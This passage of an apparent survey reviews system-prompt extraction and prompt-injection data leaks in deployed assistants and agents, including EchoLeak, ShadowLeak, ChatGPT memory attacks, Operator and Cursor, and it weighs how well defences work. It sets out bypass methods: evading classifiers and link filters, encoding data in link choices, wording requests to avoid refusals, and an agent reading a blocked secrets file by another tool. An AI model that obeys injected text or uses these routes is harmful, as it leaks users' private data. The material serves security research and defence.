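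How accurate the recovered text must be depends on its intended use. A competitor imitating a travel assistant can work from a good paraphrase, but an attacker who plans to trigger email tool calls in other users' sessions needs the tool's exact name and arguments.

### From handwritten requests to automated search

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two aims of prompt injection that Perez and Ribeiro distinguished in 2022. Goal hijacking makes a model do something other than its task, such as output a chosen string, while prompt leaking makes it reveal the application's original instructions. The fixed-string attacks on images were a form of goal hijacking. An attacker can't optimise for a leaked prompt in the same way, because he has never seen the text.

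Attackers can get round this by developing a request on a model whose system prompts they already know, then trying it on the real product. PLeak, a method from 2024, works this way. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a shift from handwritten requests to automated search that includes PLeak and LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. Other attackers spread the request over a conversation and revise it after each reply. Some never ask for the prompt and instead infer it from the product's answers to ordinary questions.

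### How the measures disagree

A verbatim match requires the exact text. Text similarity counts shared words and phrases. To compare meaning, researchers usually have an embedding model turn each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with related content get similar lists. The score for two lists u and v is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

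A behavioural test instead gives the recovered prompt to a model and checks whether it acts like the original product.

Suppose a shop's system prompt reads: "You are Pip, an assistant for a garden shop. Recommend only plants in stock. Never offer discounts above 10%." An attacker obtains two versions:

- **A:** "You are Pip, an assistant for a garden shop. Recommend only plants in stock. Always offer discounts above 10%."
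- **B:** "Pip helps customers of a garden centre, suggests nothing that is sold out and takes at most a tenth off the price."

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim match | fail | fail |
| Share of the original's 19 words present | 95% | 16% |
| Original sentences with the right meaning | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Expected reply to a request for 15% off | agrees, unlike the original | refuses, like the original |
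| Expected reply to a question about roses in stock | like the original | like the original |

Word overlap strongly favours A, which gets the discount rule backwards. The behavioural test exposes the mistake, but only if someone asks about discounts.

Real scores show the same problem. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Semantic Router*) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the coming meetings. A version that told the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of text overlap, while a correct version in a different format scored 27. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, also ranked the reversed instruction higher, at 97 against 87.

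Comparing whole texts by meaning doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, attacks tried to recover a stock-control bot's prompt. One attack obtained only the bot's report form, with the fields marked as unavailable and a request for a product number. It scored 82.9 for similarity of meaning, barely below the 85.2 for a recovery that included all three tools and the rules for using them.

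Li and colleagues therefore also measure the share of the prompt's important terms, such as tool names and constraints, that the attacker recovers. The form scored 43% and the fuller recovery scored 100%. But the fuller recovery also listed duties that the model had invented, including regulatory compliance and supplier reliability, and the measure doesn't penalise such additions.

### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

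An attacker without the true text can't use any of these measures directly, but can ask several times and compare the answers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Just Ask* with a coding agent that chooses among 28 handwritten strategies, half of them single requests and half plans for longer conversations. The agent favours strategies that have worked on the current target or that it has rarely tried.

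In January 2026, the researchers ran the agent on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They scored each model's answers for consistency by averaging two measures: how similar the answers were when the agent repeated one strategy, and how similar they were across different strategies. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached it. For 33 of them, the agent needed only a single request about their instructions.

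This 100% success rate measures how consistent the models' answers were, not how accurate. The researchers classified only 2% of the recoveries (one model, xAI's Grok) as verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general promises to be helpful and harmless.

The main evidence for using consistency comes from tests with a known prompt, where it correlated at 0.94 with the recovered text's similarity to the original. The researchers also checked some extractions against outside sources. Their version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI published. For part of Claude Code, the similarity was 0.94 to text that others took from the installed software. For two open-source coding tools, the similarity was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI.

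In all these checks, there was a substantial prompt to find. Agreement is much weaker evidence if a model might give the same wrong answer every time. By Bayes' rule,

P(true | agree) = P(agree | true) P(true) / [P(agree | true) P(true) + P(agree | false) P(false)]

Suppose half of all recoveries are genuine, and genuine ones agree 95% of the time. Agreement then raises the chance that a recovery is genuine from 50% to 83% if false ones agree 20% of the time, but only to 54% if false ones agree 80% of the time.

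Repeated attempts to extract a system prompt can return the same false answer for several reasons. The model may have learned in training what system prompts usually contain and produce the same typical rules whenever someone asks. It may leave out the same sensitive paragraph each time, or a developer may have planted a decoy. In a long conversation, the model can also repeat something it made up earlier.

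Zheng and colleagues found clear signs of such shared errors. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those did not name the right one under any strategy. The researchers attribute the errors to training data that came from other companies' models. Some of the 41 may not have had a hidden prompt, since developers who use a model through an API normally supply the system prompt. A model with no prompt to copy could still pass by describing its usual behaviour in similar words each time.

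### Telling the model not to reveal the prompt

Zheng and colleagues also placed known prompts in four commercial models and added two kinds of protection. The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the true text, so a lower score is safer.

| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" | Detailed description of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
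| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

A plain instruction lowered the average by only 6.0% and slightly raised Claude's score. Describing the known attacks lowered the average by 18.4%.

Measuring only similarity of meaning may understate how much an instruction protects. Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With their own extraction method, similarity of meaning fell by 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6, while the share of important terms recovered fell by 71%, from 49.9% to 14.6%. An instruction that hardly changes the similarity score may therefore still keep most tool names and rules from the attacker. Zheng and colleagues don't report term recovery, so we can't tell whether the same happened in their test.

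Planting a secret in the prompt avoids the problem of partial scores. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave each of 363 models a random code of 16 letters and digits and ordered it never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher for much of the work, then tried to extract the code. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model has practically no chance of guessing the right one, and a correct answer must have come from the prompt.

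The agent obtained the code from 296 models (82%). Fifty resisted every attempt, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test properly. The agent kept changing methods until one worked, so 82% is the share of models that revealed the code at least once, not the success rate of a single request. More than half of the successful requests involved a language other than English, most often French.

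Serpa and colleagues caution that a code with no stated purpose may be easier to obtain than a password or a card number, which a model might be more likely to withhold. In the simulated bank, most models withheld passwords but sent other details, which suggests that the type of information matters. A short code is also easier to reproduce than a prompt of several thousand words. However, the test counts only exact copies, so it misses models that revealed part of the code or an encoded version.

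### Coding agents that copy their prompts into a tool call

Xie and colleagues attacked six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They connected their own tool to each agent and gave it an argument whose natural value was the agent's hidden instructions. When the agent called the tool, the model often filled in this argument as a routine step, even when it refused a direct request for the same text. Jia and colleagues' malicious tools collected a user's context in much the same way, but Xie and colleagues' attacker runs the agent on his own computer. The product's instructions are the same for every user, so the attacker also learns the instructions in everyone else's copy.

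The researchers first built imitations of the six agents, using system prompts that others had leaked online. Even if the leaked prompts differed from those in the real products, the researchers knew exactly which prompts the imitations used and could compare each recovered prompt with the original. Averaged over five models, the new method achieved a semantic similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 for every agent, while no older method exceeded 0.69. PLeak, which the researchers had tuned on the much older Llama 2, scored lowest, at 0.16 to 0.24.

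Even the best recoveries were not exact. On the imitation of Cursor, the tool reached a similarity of 0.95, but its normalised edit distance, where 0 means identical text, was 0.375. For Claude Code, the distance was 0.647. A middling similarity can also mean little, since some of the outputs behind the older methods' scores were refusals.

For the real products, Xie and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with, so they pooled the sentences that all methods had extracted from the same agent and model:

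pseudo-recall = sentences found by one method / sentences found by all methods together

If only one method finds anything, it scores 1.00, even if it finds just a small part of the prompt. The researchers also ran each method ten times and kept the run that extracted the most text, as a patient attacker would. They checked the extracted passages by hand and found coherent roles, rules and tool descriptions, which makes it unlikely that the model invented everything but doesn't show that the text is complete.

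The tool extracted some of the prompt in 19 of the 25 combinations of agent and model, and it did better than every older method in 18. GPT-5 resisted best. Of the five agents that offered it, it leaked only in Cline and revealed nothing to any method in the other four. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot, the tool scored only 0.13, while an older, direct request scored 0.87. The researchers think Gemini filters what it writes in tool calls more strictly than what it writes in chat.

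Results on the imitations suggest that the models alone don't explain this resistance. The five models averaged 0.949 on the imitation of Cursor, so each must have scored at least about 0.74, because the maximum score is 1. Yet in the real Cursor, the tool obtained nothing from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Something in the product or its settings probably helped, though we can't tell what it was from the study. These results also come from older releases, and the researchers tested the newer ones only for a later stage of the attack.

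Ten attempts per combination is a small number, but some published rates come from fewer. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% for attempts to extract secrets or protected files from groups of cooperating agents, each based on five trials. The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 1 to 72%, 15 to 95% and 48 to 100%, so even the 20% and 100% results are compatible with the same underlying rate.

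### When the attacker sees only actions

A chatbot's user can read everything it writes in its reply. An agent that operates a phone or a browser may show only clicks and typed text. Li and colleagues express the difference as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where x is the attacker's request, θ is the system prompt and y is what he can observe. For a chatbot, f changes nothing. For an agent, f discards the model's reasoning and most of its text, so the attacker has less to work with.

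The researchers tested six such agents, all running on GPT-4o. They put the request in visible text on a web page, and the agent typed its response. Their own method reconstructs the prompt section by section, using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. The table gives its results.

| Agent | Works on | Similarity of meaning | Important terms recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | phone | 82.5 | 76.9% |
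| AppAgent | phone | 82.5 | 33.3% |
| BrowserUse | web | 86.2 | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | web | 78.0 | 4.0% |
| Agent-S | computer | 86.8 | 34.6% |
| UFO | computer | 79.3 | 17.1% |

Five older methods mostly recovered none of the important terms. The new method did better on five of the six agents and tied with one older method on BrowserUse, but it recovered much more than a third of the terms only on MobileAgent. MobileAgent and AppAgent have the same similarity score, even though the attacker recovered more than twice the share of terms from MobileAgent as from AppAgent.

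Li and colleagues attribute the poor result for SeeAct to its wordy tool descriptions, in which useful terms are a small part of the text. This is plausible, but each agent has only one system prompt and the agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wordiness. Chatbot tests support the broader point that longer prompts are harder to extract. An older extraction method became less accurate as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. Its accuracy also fell when the researchers hid everything except the final answer.

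Behaviour was also hard to copy. Agents run on prompts recovered by the older methods produced internal text that resembled the original agent's, but most did not choose the same actions, which matter more to someone trying to clone a product.

### Whether a system prompt should be a secret

Li and colleagues regard system prompts as valuable intellectual property because they can contain a service's working procedures, tool descriptions and safety rules. A competitor who obtains them saves the cost of developing its own. Leaked prompts can also help with later attacks. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt may reveal the conditions under which a model makes exceptions to its rules, which an attacker can pretend to meet. Xie and colleagues used the tool names and formatting they recovered to write injections that made coding agents run an attacker's commands.

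How much the recovered text contributes to an injection's success is less certain. On Li and colleagues' chatbots, a simple injection succeeded 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.7% of the time with the best one, but the two injections were also worded differently. Injections that included text from an older extraction method succeeded 40.7% of the time, even though that method recovered only 0.3% of the important terms. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the new wording or the added length. Xie and colleagues didn't compare their injections with versions written without the recovered details, so their results don't show how much those details helped either.

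In guidance that Serpa and colleagues quote, the security organisation OWASP says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. OWASP also tells developers to keep passwords, access keys and database connection details out of it. A leak then does much less harm to a developer who follows this advice. A customer who extracts the garden shop's discount limit from the prompt learns how far he can bargain, but he can't get a larger discount by persuading the model to ignore the limit if the checkout software also enforces it.

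Many prompts are already public. xAI publishes Grok's, and anyone can read the prompts of open-source coding tools in their source code. Online collections contain extracted prompts from more than 30 AI products, according to Serpa and colleagues, and one has over 137,000 stars on GitHub. Developers whose prompts are public have to design their products on the assumption that competitors and attackers have read them, and the contents can still be useful to either.

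The two positions mostly concern different losses. A company can reasonably want to keep a prompt it spent months developing from its rivals, and making extraction slower or less accurate helps. A password in the same prompt needs stronger protection, because an attacker who extracts it once has full use of it. Serpa and colleagues' results give developers little reason to rely on a model to keep a password secret.

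## Leaks demonstrated in deployed assistants

The leaks in this section expose data from users' own mail, files and conversations, so they harm users, whereas extracting a system prompt harms the company that wrote it.

A demonstration on a working product can show that a complete attack path existed, which a simulation can't. The attacker's text reached the model, the model had private data in its context window, and a request carrying that data left the product. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack works, because researchers usually revise their text until it succeeds and publish that version, often without counting the failures. Even one success in one fair attempt would be consistent with any true success rate above about 2.5%, by the usual 95% interval. Vendors often fix the product before publication, so nobody else can repeat the test. All the cases described here are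 researchers' demonstrations, which don't show that criminals ever used these paths, and none is a known theft.

### Image links and memory in ChatGPT

The earliest of these leaks used an image link, the same channel that *Imprompter* later used against LeChat. Willison (2023) described it in April 2023 and credited Roman Samoilenko with the discovery. Samoilenko prepared a web page that added an instruction to text users copied from it, and the user then pasted both into ChatGPT. ChatGPT put chat data into the address of an image, which the browser loaded because nothing checked the image's source. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post from the same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger put the instruction in content that a ChatGPT plugin fetched, so the user only had to ask for that content and did not have to paste anything.

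Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI and to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had it too. Microsoft blocked such images in May 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a later post on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI released its first fix in December. According to another post, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the ChatGPT web page now checked an image's address with an OpenAI server before loading it. The server rejected an image address that contained someone's email, but it accepted some that contained a single character. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, and he used two of them to send the word "hi".

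This check ran in the web page, so OpenAI had to add it separately to each of its apps. The macOS app still lacked it in 2024, when Rehberger demonstrated a much larger leak, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. After reading the attacker's text, ChatGPT stored an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent the attacker all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those in new chats. According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed his first report as a "safety" matter rather than a security one, and issued a partial fix after he built a working demonstration. The fix came in September 2024, the month OpenAI extended memory to free and paying users, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

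By 2025, any successful injection could also reach information about past chats, because ChatGPT put it into the system prompt. Rehberger demonstrated such an attack in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, and found that some address-check bypasses he had reported in October 2024 still worked.

OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. ChatGPT now allows an address if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it or the user has typed it. An address the model has just built from private data fails this test. But an attacker whose site has 36 pages on the crawler's list can assign a character to each page and have the model visit the pages in the order that spells out the data. Each visit then conveys about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36). With 1,000 pages standing for common words, each visit would convey about 10 bits. Rehberger notes that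 OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper on the check.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Ravia's team at Aim Labs used an email to make Copilot send out the most sensitive information in its context window.

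The email had to get past four safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed instructions that seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common notation for them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any other address on request, and this passed the data on. Copilot normally names its sources, but it left out the email because the text told the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

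Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to open the email or follow a link. But someone still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and an email about a single topic would seldom come up. The team considered repeating the instructions with random character changes. A language model could still read the altered copies, but they would be spread across the search system's embedding space. With one OpenAI embedding model, such changes lowered a text's similarity to its original to as little as 0.7, below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. The team couldn't tailor the changes to Copilot because they didn't know how its search worked, so they wrote one long email that repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

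Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that the flaw was discovered in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures how reliably the attack worked.

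Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that assessment only three days after the flaw became public.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The ChatGPT demonstrations came two years earlier, so the claim holds only in a narrower form. Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from previous attacks more carefully, arguing that in those attacks the user had to point the assistant to the attacker's content, or the attacker could obtain only very restricted data.

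### Approved sites that pass data on

Willison has collected several demonstrations of oversights like the Teams service, in which a product sent data only to approved sites but one of those sites made the data available to the attacker.

| Product and date | Data in the demonstration | Approved destination | How the attacker got the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Sales contacts' email addresses | A domain whose registration had lapsed | The researchers registered it themselves |
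| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Code and cloud-service keys | A public site for logging web requests | Anyone can create a log there and read it |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Dozens of emails | Google's documents site | A Google Form stored the data in the address |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | The user's files | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded them to the attacker's account |

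Salesforce and Superhuman repaired their products. The weakness in Claude Cowork was already public in another form. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described how an injection could save a user's last chat as a file and upload it through the same Anthropic service. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic then accepted such flaws as reportable vulnerabilities and advised users to monitor the feature or turn it off. Three months later, the security company PromptArmor used the same route against Cowork. Claude needs Anthropic's address to work, so blocking it wasn't realistic. The software would instead have had to check whose account the upload was for.

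### The address rule for Claude's web_fetch

Anthropic restricted web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages, by whole address instead of by site. When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison (2025) noted that Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in an earlier search or fetched page. Ordinary software enforced the rule, so an instruction to add private data to the end of an address would fail however persuasive it was. The rule was incomplete because a web page can offer many links, and the model's choice among them can reveal information.

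Ayush Paul demonstrated a leak in Claude using a website for an invented coffee shop. According to dyb in *The Read-Only Lie*, he published the result on 9 July 2026. Each page offered links for the letters of the alphabet, and Claude followed one after another until it had spelled out the user's name, employer and home city, which came from its memories of past conversations. Willison (2026) adds that the site showed these links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. The attack required the user to have Claude open the site.

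With 26 links to choose from, each visit conveys about 4.7 bits, so ten visits are enough for a ten-letter name. Schwartzman's 2024 attack on ChatGPT also encoded data in the choice of link, and he found a way to send values longer than an age bracket. ChatGPT would open a shortened version of any address in the prompt, so he used the length of each shortened address to represent one digit of a postal code. ChatGPT made mistakes with this encoding until Schwartzman supplied a small program for the conversion. It opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited him to ten characters. OpenAI's bug-bounty programme marked his report as not applicable.

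Anthropic paid Paul no bounty because it said it had already found the problem. It had also warned in its documentation that some risk remained, and had listed links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses. Anthropic has since stopped web_fetch from following links on the pages it opens. Claude can still choose among the addresses in search results, but to exploit this an attacker would first have to get a suitable set of pages into those results.

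### Text that left before anyone pressed a button

In the ChatGPT Operator demonstration of February 2025, the data leaked through a text box rather than an address, so none of these address checks would have helped. Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser for its user, including on sites where the user was logged in. At certain points it paused for confirmation or asked the user to watch what it was doing. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger reports that it often asked before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing, so he built a page that sent each character to his server as soon as it appeared in the text box.

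He put the instructions in a GitHub issue, a kind of public bug report that strangers can usually post, and asked Operator to look into it. Operator followed a link from the issue to his page. It then opened the user's account settings on the forum Hacker News, copied the private email address and typed it into the text box. In a similar demonstration with Booking.com, Operator leaked a home address and a phone number.

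Rehberger reported that both the attack and the defences were unreliable. Operator once changed his GitHub status without asking for confirmation, but he could never reproduce this. When OpenAI's monitor interrupted an attack, he refined the text and tried again a few days later, and this often worked. He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The attack stopped working about two weeks after that, but he couldn't find out what OpenAI had changed.

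The security company Radware attacked Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent, in a demonstration called ShadowLeak. Its researchers sent an email containing instructions in tiny or white text that the user wouldn't notice. When the user had Deep Research go through a connected Gmail account, the agent read the instructions and visited a web address that contained data from the inbox. The Hacker News (2025) reports that neither the user's computer nor an employer's network monitoring could detect the request, because it left from OpenAI's servers, where Operator's browser also ran. Radware told OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the problem in early August.

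*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. But victims would have had little chance of noticing one, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw. The vendor's records are better evidence, but outsiders can't inspect them. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", which doesn't rule out smaller thefts that went unnoticed.

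### A support ticket that reached a coding agent

In August 2025, Zenity Labs demonstrated a leak from Cursor, a program in which developers write code with the help of an AI agent. The attack went through a tool server, software that gives an assistant access to another product using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. This server connected Cursor to Jira, where companies track work. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider could put text in front of the agent by emailing customer support.

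As Willison explains, the ticket contained encoded text that looked like part of an error report. The developer only had to ask Cursor to deal with the ticket. Cursor decoded the text and, at least some of the time, searched the company's code for an access token and sent it to Zenity's server as part of a web address. The instructions described what the token looked like and used a harmless name for it instead of "key" or "password", because models often refuse to steal keys. Such refusals are consistent with the refusals to reveal passwords in the banking simulations.

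Unlike the malicious tools in Jia and colleagues' study, the Jira server worked as intended. It delivered the ticket, but with no indication to Cursor that a stranger had written the contents. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to review each server and to use only those with trusted content. Willison doubts that this is practical, since attackers have so many ways to get text into a company's systems.

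### Exact templates and ordinary requests

All these attacks used ordinary language on capable models. The model could copy the required format from the attacker's text, which is much easier than altering an image's pixels to make the model output every bracket correctly. The attacks differ in how much of the output had to be exact.

| Case | What had to be exact | What the model could work out |
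|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image link | The image notation and the attacker's address | Which chat data to include |
| EchoLeak | An unusual image notation, with one address inside another | Which information was most sensitive |
| ShadowLeak | The attacker's address | Which inbox data to include |
| Cursor | The attacker's address and every character of the token | Where to find the token |
| web_fetch | An existing link at each step | Which letter came next |
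| Operator | The address of the page with the text box | Where to click, what to copy and where to type it |

EchoLeak had the strictest template, because an error in the notation or the nested address would have left a broken image and sent nothing. The attack on Operator had the least strict one. It needed only an ordinary request, because the browser supplied the technical format and whatever Operator typed reached the server, even if it was incomplete.

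The type of data also affects how much accuracy the attacker needs. A name or home address with one wrong letter is still useful, but an access token with one wrong character is worthless. None of these reports measured how often the models made such mistakes.

Strict templates are easier for a vendor to block because software can detect an image link or an unfamiliar address and reject it every time, which is how Microsoft and Salesforce responded. But users often want an agent to type an email address into a web page, so the software has to determine whether this user wanted it on this page. Operator's monitor did this inconsistently.

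### How connected tools add to the risk

Each new tool can add private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Suppose an assistant has three tools that can return untrusted text, three that can read private data and two that can send data out. There are then 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible routes for a leak. Adding one tool that does all three raises the number to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Not every route would work, but the developer has to consider them all.

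Browser agents are an extreme case because they can use any site where the user is logged in. In the Operator demonstration, text on GitHub led to a leak from Hacker News, two sites connected only by the user's browser. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that its browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it gets more useful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, a Radware researcher makes the same point about ChatGPT's links to other accounts. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025).

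Some tools can leak data even though they aren't meant to send it out. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool in the note-taking product Notion accepted a full web address as a query. Hidden text in a PDF made the agent put a client list into such an address and search for it, which sent the list out. An agent can also use one tool to get around a restriction on another. In the Antigravity demonstration, Google's Gemini model could not open a file of secret keys with the file-reading tools, so it printed the file with a command-line tool.

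An attack that writes to an assistant's memory can outlast the conversation where it began. In April 2026, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* described a picture containing a puzzle that led Claude to store four false facts about its user, including that the user worked as an astronaut at NASA. Claude remarked that something looked suspicious but saved them anyway. The test did not leak any data, but SpAIware had already shown that a stored instruction can do so.

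Even when an attack fails, an assistant can save parts of it in its memory. IronCore Labs sent hostile emails to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on a ChatGPT 5.4 model. The agent recognised many of the attacks, but it copied or summarised parts of them in the daily notes it keeps for later reference. When it reads those notes again, the text comes from its own records rather than a stranger's email. Ye and colleagues' results on role confusion suggest that this could make an instruction more persuasive, although they didn't test memory files.

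Asking users to approve each action protects them less than it seems to. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and one approval request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the figure to support replacing most approval requests with automatic checks, but even twice that refusal rate would be worryingly low.

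An agent that can run programs poses a further problem because a program can read and send files without another tool call. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, from around the start of September 2026, describes an attack that Rehberger began by asking Anthropic's coding agent for a summary of a web page. In his most successful tests, the agent went on to execute the attacker's code 80% of the time. That figure measures how often the code ran, not how often data leaked. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

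The record of where text came from can also be lost when one agent passes the text to another. In the Antigravity demonstration, the main agent read the attacker's web page and then told a second agent, which controlled the browser, to visit an address containing the stolen data. The second agent received this as an instruction from its own system. Shared memory can create the same problem between products from different companies. Anthropic's *MCP Memory* (2026), an entry in its directory of connectors, describes a third-party service that gives Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT a common memory. An instruction that one assistant stores there could reach another that never read the original page. Anthropic also warns in the entry that it doesn't control which tools outside developers offer and can't verify that those tools will work as intended.

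## How well defences stop the leaks

Before a user's data can reach an attacker, the assistant has to read the attacker's text, obey it and put the data into a tool call, and the runtime has to send that call. A defence can interrupt the leak at any of these steps. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act on the text, the model or the execution of tool calls.

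*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. An agent can't fully plan these tasks in advance, because each one depends on a helpful instruction the agent finds along the way, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o. The attack success rates count any goal the attacker achieved, not only leaks.

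| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Spotlighting | Markers around tool output | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan, with tracking of data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
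| DRIFT | Initial plan that a model may revise | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Tool filter | Only the tools the task seems to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |

Several of the lowest attack rates belong to agents that did almost no work for the user.

### Screening what the assistant reads

Detectors like the one in the banking tests check each tool result before the main model sees it, and either discard suspicious text or stop the run. ProtectAI and PIGuard blocked nearly all the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests, but they also blocked the helpful instructions. PromptGuard2 let the agent finish its tasks when there was no attack, but it missed most attacks. When it did catch one, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed.

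Some defences also make agents much less able to complete simpler tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo, where an agent can plan most tasks from the start. Even without an attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

Li and colleagues object that the same sentence can be helpful in one place and malicious in another, so its wording alone isn't enough to identify an attack. Attacks are also rare, which makes false alarms a problem even for an accurate detector. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless pages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

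Filters can be combined with other defences, and some newer ones remove only the suspicious sentences and keep the rest of the page. A filter has the least information to work with when the user's request is vague. With no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text decide what to do, for example by asking the model to carry out everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded 43 to 64% of the time when the request named the action.

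### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers proposed the first such training in 2024 and tried it on GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection and system-prompt extraction as failures of the same priority ranking, since in both cases a lower-ranked source can override a higher-ranked one.

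Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define precisely how a model should apply OpenAI's ranking, which puts system messages first and tool output last. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions from source i. Starting with the highest-ranked source, the model narrows the set:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any responses remain, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

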